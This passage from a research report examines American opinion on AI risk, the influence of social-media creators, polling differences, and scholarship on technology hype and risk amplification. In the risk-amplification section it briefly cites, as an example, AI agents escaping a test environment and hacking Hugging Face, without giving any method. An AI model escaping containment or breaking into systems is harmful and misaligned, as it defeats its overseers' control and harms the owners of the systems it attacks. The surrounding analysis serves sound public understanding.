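Following either kind of progressive creator made people's political positions more liberal by about 0.1 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Chmel and colleagues note that this is larger than the typical effect of campaign messages or partisan media.

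Overall, the mostly apolitical creators changed policy views about as much as the political creators did, and changed feelings towards the parties less. But they made an average of about 23 political videos each during the experiment, compared with about 148 for each political creator. Chmel and colleagues estimate that, per political video, the mostly apolitical creators had about three times as much effect on feelings towards the parties. Participants also rated them as more informative and trustworthy.

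Trust may explain the difference, but so may diminishing returns. If each creator's first 20 political videos persuaded one follower apiece and the rest persuaded nobody, a creator who made 23 would seem more than six times as persuasive per video as one who made 148, even if followers trusted both equally. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary how often the same creators discussed politics.

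The size of the effect also depends on the comparison group. Just before the election, people who followed mostly apolitical creators were about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than the placebo group on an overall index, but at most 0.04 more liberal than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The placebo group had become more conservative, perhaps because they spent more time on social media when right-leaning content was doing well. Some of the authors manage the fellowship that supported these creators' policy videos, although only the academic authors could see the data.

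Shorter exposure may not be enough to change attitudes. Chmel and colleagues report that a month-long field experiment by Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave (2026), *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?*, found no change in students' attitudes.

Even the longer experiment did not systematically change which issues people thought were important. Rutgers' *How Social Media Creators Shape Mass Politics* (2026), an announcement of a talk about the experiment, lists "civic engagement" among the things that increased, but the paper found no significant effect on voting or protesting. If the same is true of AI, a creator who usually posts recipes might convince followers that AI threatens their jobs without leading them to rank AI above housing costs or write to a politician.

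Build American AI had a similar idea when it started its campaign with women who post about family and lifestyle. But the fellowship behind the policy videos lasts a year, includes fact-checking, and lets creators choose their subjects and speak in their own voice. That is different from buying a single video and supplying sample wording. An abrupt change of subject can also put followers off. Chmel and colleagues cite a study which found that when Instagram influencers started posting about politics after the Israel-Hamas war began, their most loyal followers engaged with them less.

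## Surveys of what the public believes and where it hears it

The experiment with progressive creators changed followers' policy views but not which issues they thought most important. National polls show a similar split over AI, with most Americans expressing worry when asked about it but hardly any naming it as the country's most important problem.

### How worried people are

In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel (*American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52% the following August, and has been between 50% and 52% in each of the three yearly polls since. The AI 2027 video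 and Shumer's essay together drew tens of millions of views, but the national share did not visibly change.

That total stayed steady, but opinion shifted considerably among age groups. The table shows the percentage of each age group that was more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
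|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 56 | 59 |

Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. Frightening media coverage would not by itself explain the fall in the older group.

Gallup asked a different question and found a different trend. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but almost the same as the 40% recorded in 2023. A creator could truthfully say that this figure rose eight points in a year or that it has barely changed in three. Another 52% think AI does equal amounts of harm and good, so it would be wrong to say that most Americans think AI does more harm than good, even though most respondents to Pew's poll were more concerned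 than excited.

People also have mixed feelings that a single-choice question can't record. When YouGov (2026) let people select every word that described how they felt about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical".

### Jobs in general and one's own job

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but the size of that majority varies by 14 points across three 2026 polls. Pew and Gallup asked about this, as did CBS News (2026) in May. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a broader question about AI's impact on employment.

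| Pollster | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026 | Whether AI will increase or reduce the number of US jobs over the next 10 years | 79% reduce |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference "over the next 20 years" | 71% fewer, 5% more, 10% not much difference, 14% not sure |
| CBS News, May 2026 | Whether AI will "increase, decrease, or not have any impact on the number of jobs" | 65% decrease, 18% increase, 17% no effect |
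| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | What type of impact AI will have on "employment and jobs" over the next 10 years | 58% negative, 12% positive, 23% equal |

The share of people who expected AI to create jobs was more than three times as high in the CBS News poll as in Pew's. This may be because Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and CBS reported no such option, so some people with no firm opinion probably had to pick an answer. The Annenberg question also differs in letting people weigh the quality of jobs against their number. Despite these differences, the share expecting job loss has risen in both polls that repeated their questions, from 64% to 71% in two years at Pew and from 73% to 79% in one year at Gallup.

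Far fewer people fear for their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 30% of employed people were very or somewhat concerned in March that AI "may make your job obsolete", up from 21% in April 2025.

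The Annenberg survey found that 29% of adults worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. But 30% of the sample weren't working, and among those who were, the share is about 41%. It may be that high because the question included losing some hours, which is less severe than becoming obsolete.

The two sets of answers can both be right. If AI eliminated one job in 20, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would the 95% of workers who expected to keep theirs. The gap fits a 1984 proposal by the psychologists Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook that media reports change people's view of the risk to society more than their view of the risk to themselves. But the gap isn't evidence that the media caused the worry, because people also know more about their own jobs than about the whole economy.

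### Belief that AI could end humanity

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, and at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. The combined share fell from 46% to 43% in a November poll by YouGov (2023) and, according to MarketingProfs, to 36% in late 2024, while AI systems improved quickly and prominent researchers kept issuing warnings. It had risen again when YouGov (2025) repeated the question after March 2025.

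This question is a poor measure of how likely people think extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 2% may be very concerned because the outcome would be so bad, while someone who puts it at 30% but thinks extinction would be 500 years away may not be concerned at all. Other questions produce very different totals.

- In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls, including the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey of five countries, were concerned about losing control of AI.
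- In 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. This could include people who were thinking of nuclear weapons.
- In Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% of American voters said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct.

Many people probably haven't worked out a consistent view of AI risk. Android Central describes an October 2025 poll in which most Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity one day, while 61% thought it was likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", so at least 11% must have said both were likely. An AI less intelligent than humans could still kill everyone, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, but it seems unlikely that so many people had this in mind.

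### Support for regulation

In the Annenberg survey of June and July 2026, 68% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% thought it had done about the right amount and 8% too much. Majorities of both Democrats (80%) and Republicans (58%) chose "too little". In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026), 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The higher figure may not mean stronger support for regulation, because a person who wants Congress to override strict state laws could also call the matter urgent.

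*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. Campaigns such as Build American AI's, which asked creators to present AI as a race against China, therefore emphasize a goal that fewer adults consider this important than human control or protecting workers.

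Few people will say that human control of AI is unimportant, so asking whether it matters doesn't show what they would give up for it. More specific proposals can also get high support. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that 63% of Americans in 2023 supported banning AI that is smarter than humans. But the survey tested policies with statements such as "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs", and some people tend to agree with any statement they read. Support might be lower if the question also described the drawbacks of a ban.

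Attitudes outside the United States vary with the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 European Union survey in which more than 60% of Europeans viewed AI and robots at work positively, but 84% wanted them carefully managed. In Seismic's own survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, 57% were concerned about jobs and only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Because the surveys asked about different things, a campaigner and an AI company could each quote a result that supports their position.

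### What people mention without prompting

Each month, Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words and may name more than one problem. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI. The nearest is "advancement of computers/technology", which no more than 1% of people mentioned in any month from March to September 2026. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

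Some of the worry about AI may be counted in other categories. A person who fears that AI will take their job might answer "unemployment", but only 1% to 3% gave that answer in those months. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults in July, and fewer than 0.5% of them, or about five people, mentioned technology.

In Jain's poll of 3,008 voters, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, about 2% did both. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to rounding. Believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity seems to make almost no difference to whether a voter treats it as a top issue.

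Jain concludes in the article's title that these voters "don't care", but they may instead expect extinction in the distant future, doubt that politicians could prevent it, or rank AI as their third most important issue. Some may also have answered a strange question quickly without believing their answer.

Seismic's June 2025 survey found that AI ranked low among people's concerns across its five countries combined, below war, unemployment, mental health and climate change. Seismic wants AI to become a bigger political issue, so it has an interest in showing that existing campaigns haven't achieved this. But Gallup's independent results in *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) are similar, with the economy, work, governance and safety as the leading concerns across 107 countries.

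Web searches are another measure of what people think about without being asked. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement on extinction. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. These cases, which involved teenagers, apparently led more people to look up regulation than years of warnings about extinction had.

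### Before and after September 2026

Gallup words its open question the same way every month, so the results from around Coxon's resignation can be compared directly. In both August and September, 1% of respondents named technology. Coxon's post had 169 million views, but it didn't turn AI into one of the country's main concerns that month. It may still have had a small effect that the poll missed. Gallup's September poll began a week before the post, and in a sample of 1,200, an increase from 0.6% to 1.4% would be only about ten people and would round to 1% both times.

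Polls about the speed of AI development are harder to compare. In the September AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found 63%, 19% and 2%, with 16% not sure. The majorities are nearly identical, but if we leave out the people who were unsure, Pew's figure becomes 75%, and the share saying "too fast" seems to have fallen 10 points by September, the opposite of what Coxon hoped for. The fall probably appears because many unsure people choose "about right" when a poll doesn't offer "not sure".

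Two polls by the same company can differ by several points within weeks. YouGov (2026) found in early May that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. At the end of the month it asked a similar question and got roughly 65%, judging by its figures for each party. To show that a viral post changed public opinion, researchers would need to find a much larger shift or ask the same people the same question both times.

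The Annenberg researchers questioned the same people twice, in February–March and June–July 2026, and reached 1,241 of the original 1,330 the second time. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. But the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. The share who said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI didn't rise either. It was 78% in the first survey and 76% in the second.

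### Where people get their news

Social media has become a major source of news in general, especially for the young. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025 found that social media and video platforms had, for the first time, overtaken other sources of news in the US. In the previous week, 54% of Americans had got news from them, compared with 50% from television and 48% from news websites and apps.

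Pew found in 2024 that 21% of American adults, and 37% of those under 30, regularly got news from influencers. It also studied 500 popular news influencers and found that 77% had never worked for a news organization. Still, about two thirds of the people who got news from influencers said this news had helped them understand current events better.

Young adults trust information from social media about as much as information from national news organizations. In a 2025 Pew poll, 50% of adults under 30 had at least some trust in information from social media, and 51% had at least some trust in information from national news organizations. Among all adults, the figures were 37% and 56%. Trust in a type of source is a crude measure, because a viewer may distrust TikTok in general and still believe a creator they watch every day.

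These surveys covered news of every kind, so the share of people who get news on a platform doesn't show how much of that news is about AI. Someone who follows the election on TikTok may learn about AI from a colleague, a chatbot or a film.

### Whether heavy users of social media think differently

Adults under 30 get more news from influencers than older adults do, and their concern about AI has risen the most. It is hard to tell from polls whether the two are connected, because pollsters usually break down their results on AI by age, party or use of AI tools, and much less often by what people watch. The Annenberg survey comes fairly close to measuring what people watch, because it asked how much they had heard, read or seen about AI.

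| Group | Had heard at least a moderate amount | Expected AI's impact on the US to be negative |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 89% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 69% | 30% |
| Heavy users of AI | 91% | 29% |
| People who had not used AI in the past month | 53% | 54% |

The age groups that have heard more about AI are gloomier about it, but heavy users, who have also heard more than non-users, are more hopeful. The odds of a negative view are almost three times as high among non-users as among users, though these figures don't control for age, education or anything else. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may avoid it.

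Other studies disagree in the same way. In the late 2024 YouGov poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of everyone surveyed. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites a study from Taiwan in which people who followed more science news viewed AI more favourably, and another in which people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI riskier. None of these studies covered short-form video, so there is little direct evidence on whether its heavy users hold different beliefs about AI risk.

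Even a clear correlation wouldn't show that videos had changed anyone's mind, because age alone could produce it. In Gallup's poll, 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, which implies about 37% of everyone else. Suppose half of the heavy users of short video are under 30, but only a tenth of light users are. Then even if video had no effect, 42% of heavy users and 38% of light users would think AI did more harm than good.

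Researchers can correct for age, education, income and party by comparing heavy and light users who are alike in these respects. Selection is harder to correct for, because people who already fear AI may seek out videos about it. Feeds make this worse by showing more such videos to anyone who lingers on one. A survey would then find that people who see many alarming videos are unusually alarmed, even if the videos had no effect.

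TikTok use can't by itself explain why the share of adults under 30 who are more concerned than excited about AI has risen from 29% in 2022 to 55%, because the app was already hugely popular with them in 2022. But their feeds may now contain more AI content. Young people have also had other reasons to worry, such as falling employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A graduate who can't find work may spend more time watching videos and also become more worried about AI, without either causing the other.

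Asking the same people twice would show whether heavy viewers of short video later become more worried than light viewers who started with the same opinions, but it would take a big sample. In the Annenberg panel, the estimated change in opposition to data centres has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. If a quarter of the panel watched a lot of short video, the margin of error for the difference between their change and everyone else's would be about 8 points. A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. A larger one could still be explained by job loss or some other event. Randomly changing what people see, as the feed experiments did, avoids that problem.

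### The public and the experts

AI experts are more optimistic than the public on most questions. In a Pew study published in April 2025, 56% of 1,013 American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 39% of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 64% of the public. But similar shares of the two groups worried that the government wouldn't regulate AI enough (56% of experts and 58% of the public).

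Brauner and colleagues compared the views of 1,110 members of the public with those of 119 academic AI experts in Germany. Each person rated 15 scenarios, chosen at random from 71, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". The experts generally thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial. The two groups' ratings were closer on medical diagnosis and criminal uses of AI than on letting AI decide legal cases or make political decisions. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any single scenario.

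The experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when they judged a scenario's overall value. Suppose two people agree that a use of AI has a benefit of 3 and a risk of 3. One counts risk in full and gives it an overall value of 0, while the other counts risk at half and gives it 1.5. More information about AI wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they already agree on how large the benefit and risk are. A video that taught the public everything the experts know might therefore leave much of the gap between the two groups.

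The gap also doesn't show that the public is wrong. People who choose a career in AI probably liked the technology to begin with, and many earn their living from it. Experts on how neural networks work aren't necessarily experts on employment. The experts in the Pew study also disagreed among themselves, with 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country.

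The public isn't clearly more alarmed about extinction than researchers are. In AI Impacts' survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most of those researchers presumably wouldn't call extinction "likely", the word that 27% of voters accepted in Jain's poll, but many might say they were "concerned". To compare the two groups, a pollster would have to ask both, in the same words, for the probability of extinction over the same number of years.

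## What research on technology hype says, and whether talk of AI risk is hype

Surveys can show how worried people are about AI, but not whether the claims that worried or reassured them were exaggerated. Researchers have measured exaggeration most carefully in health news, because they can compare each story with the study behind it.

### Exaggeration in university press releases

*Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original journal articles and with 668 news stories. It looked for three kinds of exaggeration in the releases and stories: giving readers more direct advice than the article did, turning a correlation into a cause, and applying the results of animal or cell research to people. For example,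 "wine causes cancer" would exaggerate a study that found only that wine drinkers get cancer more often.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015.

| Type of exaggeration | Year of releases | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release didn't |
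|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Cause from correlation | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| People from animals or cells | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| People from animals or cells | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

In the 2011 sample, about 70% of the news stories that exaggerated a causal claim followed a press release that had already done so. Reporters with little time rely heavily on press releases, so the releases plausibly misled them. The figure doesn't prove this, because press officers and reporters may have overstated the same findings independently. The true rates of exaggeration are probably higher, because some journal articles exaggerate too.

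The results for advice did not hold up, perhaps because the measure was poor. If a study linked chocolate to better health and a press officer added a warning not to eat too much, the researchers would have counted the warning as exaggerated advice.

Universities may exaggerate in press releases to get coverage, but it isn't clear that this works. In all six comparisons in the two studies, exaggerated releases were more likely to make the news, by 1 to 12 percentage points, but none of the differences was statistically significant. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) reported broadly similar results for releases from journals. However, a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage.

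*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested whether more accurate press releases would produce more accurate news. Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 health releases before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested changes that matched causal claims to the evidence, such as replacing "increases" with "may increase" when a study had found only a correlation. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both kinds of suggestion, and a control group got only an irrelevant one, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink". The press offices could reject any suggestion.

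News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had tried to correct the claims in the press releases, and 52% when they hadn't. The effect was small partly because press offices adopted the new wording in only 35 of the 144 releases assigned to it. Most of the others were already accurate or made no causal claim. The gap was much larger when releases were compared by what they actually said, with accurate headlines 60% of the time after accurate releases and 32% after inaccurate ones. But accuracy wasn't randomly assigned in that comparison, and careful press officers may also have had clearer studies to describe.

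The universities and journals lost no coverage by being accurate, since 55% of releases made the news in both groups. A company that publishes research on AI could probably be just as careful and still get into the newspapers. The trial is weaker evidence about creators, who have to win over viewers directly instead of persuading a reporter that a study matters.

Criticism may also reduce exaggeration. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of press releases that overstated evidence of cause and effect fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after Sumner and colleagues' first study drew wide publicity. The samples were small, though, and the fall could have had other causes.

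Exaggeration about AI enters at different points. Headline writers, for example, added some to Amodei's forecast about office jobs. Researchers would have to trace each claim to its source, as these studies did, to find out who exaggerated it.

### Genomics and the uses of a promise

In June 2000, when scientists announced a first draft of the human genome, President Bill Clinton said it would revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". Reading a person's genome has since become far cheaper, and in 2023 regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. But there has been no such revolution for most diseases, and enthusiasts' predictions have changed. They first expected gene therapy to transform medicine, then the discovery of genes that predict common illnesses, then treatments tailored to each patient's DNA.

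Newspapers contributed less to hype about genetics than people often assume. In 2004, Tania Bubela and a colleague reported that only 11% of 627 newspaper articles about genetics contained moderately or highly exaggerated claims. However, only 15% of the newspaper articles and 5% of the journal articles behind them mentioned any costs or risks, so a reporter could summarize a paper faithfully and still give readers a one-sided picture.

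The sociology of expectations studies how promises about new technology affect people before anyone knows whether they will come true. One of its founders, Harro van Lente, described how a promise can turn into a requirement. Scientists say that a new technology could cure a disease, and funders find this plausible enough to set money aside. Other laboratories and companies join in, partly for the money and partly for fear of falling behind. Eventually the promise becomes a target, and anyone who misses it has to explain why. According to an article from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), collective excitement can also cloud people's judgement and pressure them to act faster.

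Promises can attract money and allies whether or not they come true, and making a promise sometimes helps it come true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chipmakers and their suppliers planned around his prediction, which helped them keep up the doubling for decades. Heavy investment in AI is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the industry's promises are realistic.

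Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) points out in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that broad promises are also easier to keep making after a failure than narrow ones. The backers of a new kind of insulin have little else to offer if it doesn't control blood sugar, but if AI doesn't replace accountants, its backers can talk about drug discovery instead. Belsunces Gonçalves calls the promise of AGI "deep hype" because it is about transforming civilization at some vague future time. Nobody can check such a promise now, so it can hold investors' attention for much longer than a claim about next year's product.

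A warning with no date has the same advantage, but some of the most famous warnings about AI, including Coxon's and Amodei's, do have dates.

### How society amplifies or dampens a risk

In 1988, Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk framework to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause a public outcry, while others that kill many people get little attention. In their framework, a reaction to a risk develops in roughly five steps. The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment can illustrate them.

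1. Something happens, or somebody reports a danger. In this case, the agents got out and hacked Hugging Face.
2. Scientists, reporters, officials, campaigners and friends pass on parts of the story. Each of these "stations" selects some details and adds an interpretation. One might describe a badly designed test, and another a machine that slipped its leash.
3. Audiences decide what the event means. They are more likely to react strongly if they hear about it often, if experts argue about it, if the accounts are dramatic, or if it seems to be a sign of worse to come.
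4. People change what they do. They might stop using a product, join a protest or demand new laws.
5. These reactions have consequences of their own, such as lost sales, lawsuits and distrust of similar technologies. Any of these can become a new event and start the process again.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is a classic example of amplification. It released little radiation but led to much stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power. Radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, is an example of the opposite. It causes thousands of lung cancer cases a year, but most people rarely think about it.

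Social media feeds add a kind of station that did not exist when the framework was published. A newspaper editor may drop a dramatic story that seems doubtful, but a feed that ranks by engagement passes stories on largely according to how people are likely to react. Feeds also respond within minutes, so the third and fourth steps can affect the second while reporters are still checking what happened.

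Critics have long objected that nobody can call a risk "amplified" without knowing its true size. Epidemiologists can estimate deaths from radon, but for extinction from AI we have only the personal judgements of researchers who disagree widely. We can use the framework to help explain how Coxon's warning spread, but not to judge whether the reaction was too strong.

### What counts as hype

Scholars disagree about whether hype must be deliberate, whether it must be false, and whether it can be pessimistic. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes the philosopher Adriana Placani, who defines AI hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". By that definition, a video that falsely claims AI has a dangerous ability is hype, as is an advertisement that falsely claims it has a useful one. A video that describes AI's abilities correctly but exaggerates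 the harm they will do would not count.

*Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy* (Belsunces Gonçalves and Bareis, 2025) describes hype as a deliberate project that often benefits elites. This view draws attention to who gains from hype, but it makes hype hard to identify because motives are seldom visible. A creator who believes a wild forecast can mislead as many people as one who doesn't.

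*Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (Intemann, 2022) defines hype as an inappropriate exaggeration of the benefits of a science or technology, or of the evidence for them. Hype can be unintentional, and it can consist entirely of true statements. For example, news stories about platelet-rich plasma injections often described famous athletes who said the treatment had helped them. Most of the stories didn't claim there was scientific evidence that it worked on sports injuries, but they also didn't mention how little there was. Intemann calls inappropriate exaggeration of risks "alarmism" instead.

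All communication about science simplifies and goes somewhat beyond the data, so it counts as hype only when it does this inappropriately. Intemann thinks that deciding what is inappropriate takes two value judgements. The first is about what the communication is for. Possible aims include accuracy, clarity, helping people predict what will happen, creating enthusiasm and building trust, and these can conflict. An optimistic sentence in a grant application does little harm because expert readers can judge it for themselves, but the same sentence in a short video may mislead viewers who can't.

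The other judgement is about how much evidence is enough, which depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose that ignoring a real danger would do harm $H$, and that reacting to a false alarm would cost $F$. If the probability that the danger is real is $p$, then reacting is the better choice on average when

$$p > \frac{F}{F + H}$$

In the late 1990s, the biologist Patricia Hunt discovered by accident that BPA, a chemical used in plastics, had damaged the eggs of her laboratory mice. She warned the public when there was little evidence of harm to people, and the industry called her alarmist. If harming babies would be 99 times as bad as needlessly replacing their bottles, a 1% chance that she was right would have been enough to justify replacing the bottles. Intemann doesn't use this calculation, but argues similarly that people who think limited evidence of harm is enough won't consider Hunt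 alarmist.

The formula shows when to act on a warning, but not how to word it. A 5% chance of human extinction would justify a great deal of caution, but not a video called "AI Will Kill Us All", because most viewers would take the title to mean that extinction was likely.

Intemann's account also makes hype harder to measure. Some researchers count how often articles mention benefits and risks, and treat a large imbalance as hype. Intemann objects that a technology's risks may really be smaller or less likely than its benefits. The same problem affects counts of alarming and promotional content about AI.

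### Critics who spread the hype they attack

In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated promises but calls the results bad instead of good. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) summarizes his view as the claim that critics often hype a technology to inflate its dangers.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of software meant to detect people's emotions from their faces. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. The paper argues that the software can't do this, and that such warnings help its makers by supporting their claims about it. Employers or schools may then be more willing to buy it.

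The mistake also draws attention away from the more likely harm. Suppose 10 people in a crowd of 10,000 are dissidents, and the software flags 70% of them and 30% of everyone else. It would flag seven dissidents and 2,997 other people. A critic who assumes the software works would worry about the seven, but the other 2,997 would have more reason to complain, because the police might question them without cause.

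Whether a warning is criti-hype therefore depends on what the technology can do. Merkley's warning is criti-hype only because the software doesn't work as advertised. A warning that AI agents can break into computer systems is different, because OpenAI's agents have done it.

Developers' language makes it harder to judge whether talk of AI risk is hype. Luccioni and LaCroix, two critics of the AI industry, use the term "glosslighting" for describing software with words that suggest human abilities while denying that the words have their usual meaning. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* argues that such language helps create the misconceptions that hype depends on. If a company says its model "reasons" and a creator warns that the model is plotting, the creator may be adding much less to the company's claim than viewers think.

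### Whether warnings of catastrophe serve AI companies

Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies Vinsel's idea to talk of AI doom, as many critics have done. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) give the fullest recent version of this argument in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*. They say that in an ordinary moral panic, politicians and newspapers exaggerate the threat from some marginal group, whereas the people who sound the alarm about AI run and finance the companies that make it. They conclude that this alarm "functions as sophisticated marketing hype".

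The argument rests on four premises:

- A warning that AI could destroy humanity implies that AI is immensely powerful.
- Belief in that power attracts investors.
- It also helps companies to get the rules they want.
- Attention and money go to imagined disasters, so companies face less pressure over the harm they do now.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue for the first premise in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They say that people who promise paradise and people who predict doom agree on the main point, that AI is becoming almost all-powerful. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give this modest support, since headlines about extinction made readers think AI somewhat more capable of causing catastrophe. But the participants rated only AI's capacity for harm, so we can't tell whether they also thought its products were worth buying.

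Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that many warnings don't involve an all-powerful machine. One such warning is that someone might use a fairly ordinary language model to help make a biological weapon, which brings a company little prestige.

#### Investors

Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, explain in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* why investors may not be put off by the risk that a company's product might kill them. Their profits are safe as long as AI stays under control, and would no longer matter if it didn't.

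Suppose an investor thinks there is a 90% chance that AI stays under control and an AI company's shares triple in value, and a 10% chance that everyone dies. The investor would die in the second case with or without the shares, so a selfish investor would consider only the first case when deciding whether to buy. A warning that persuades the investor that AI is more powerful than it seemed may therefore make the shares more attractive, even if it also makes disaster seem more likely.

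Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment and warnings increased together. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT explains both, because it excited investors and made researchers more worried about how fast the technology was developing. This explanation is simpler, although the timing alone can't rule out that warnings brought in some of the money. An experiment could test this by showing investors the same company with and without a warning from its chief executive, then asking how much they would pay for its shares.

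#### Regulation

Luccioni and LaCroix say that AI company leaders warn of catastrophe while asking for subsidized energy and looser environmental rules so they can build AI before China does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* claimed that the image of an all-powerful machine "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Price (2024) quotes and criticizes the editorial in *Big bang, low bar*.

But frightening politicians would be a risky way to avoid regulation. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. They also note that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest AI models but signed several about present problems such as deepfakes. If companies hoped that talk of catastrophe would distract lawmakers from current harms, it didn't work in that case.

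The industry's political spending also fits the premise poorly. Leading the Future campaigns for light regulation, but the sample script from its offshoot warned about China, not extinction. The premise fits Anthropic better, which helps fund a campaign for safety rules that might favour it over competitors. But a rule can help one company and also make AI safer, so Anthropic's interest doesn't show whether the rules are a good idea.

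#### Attention to present harms

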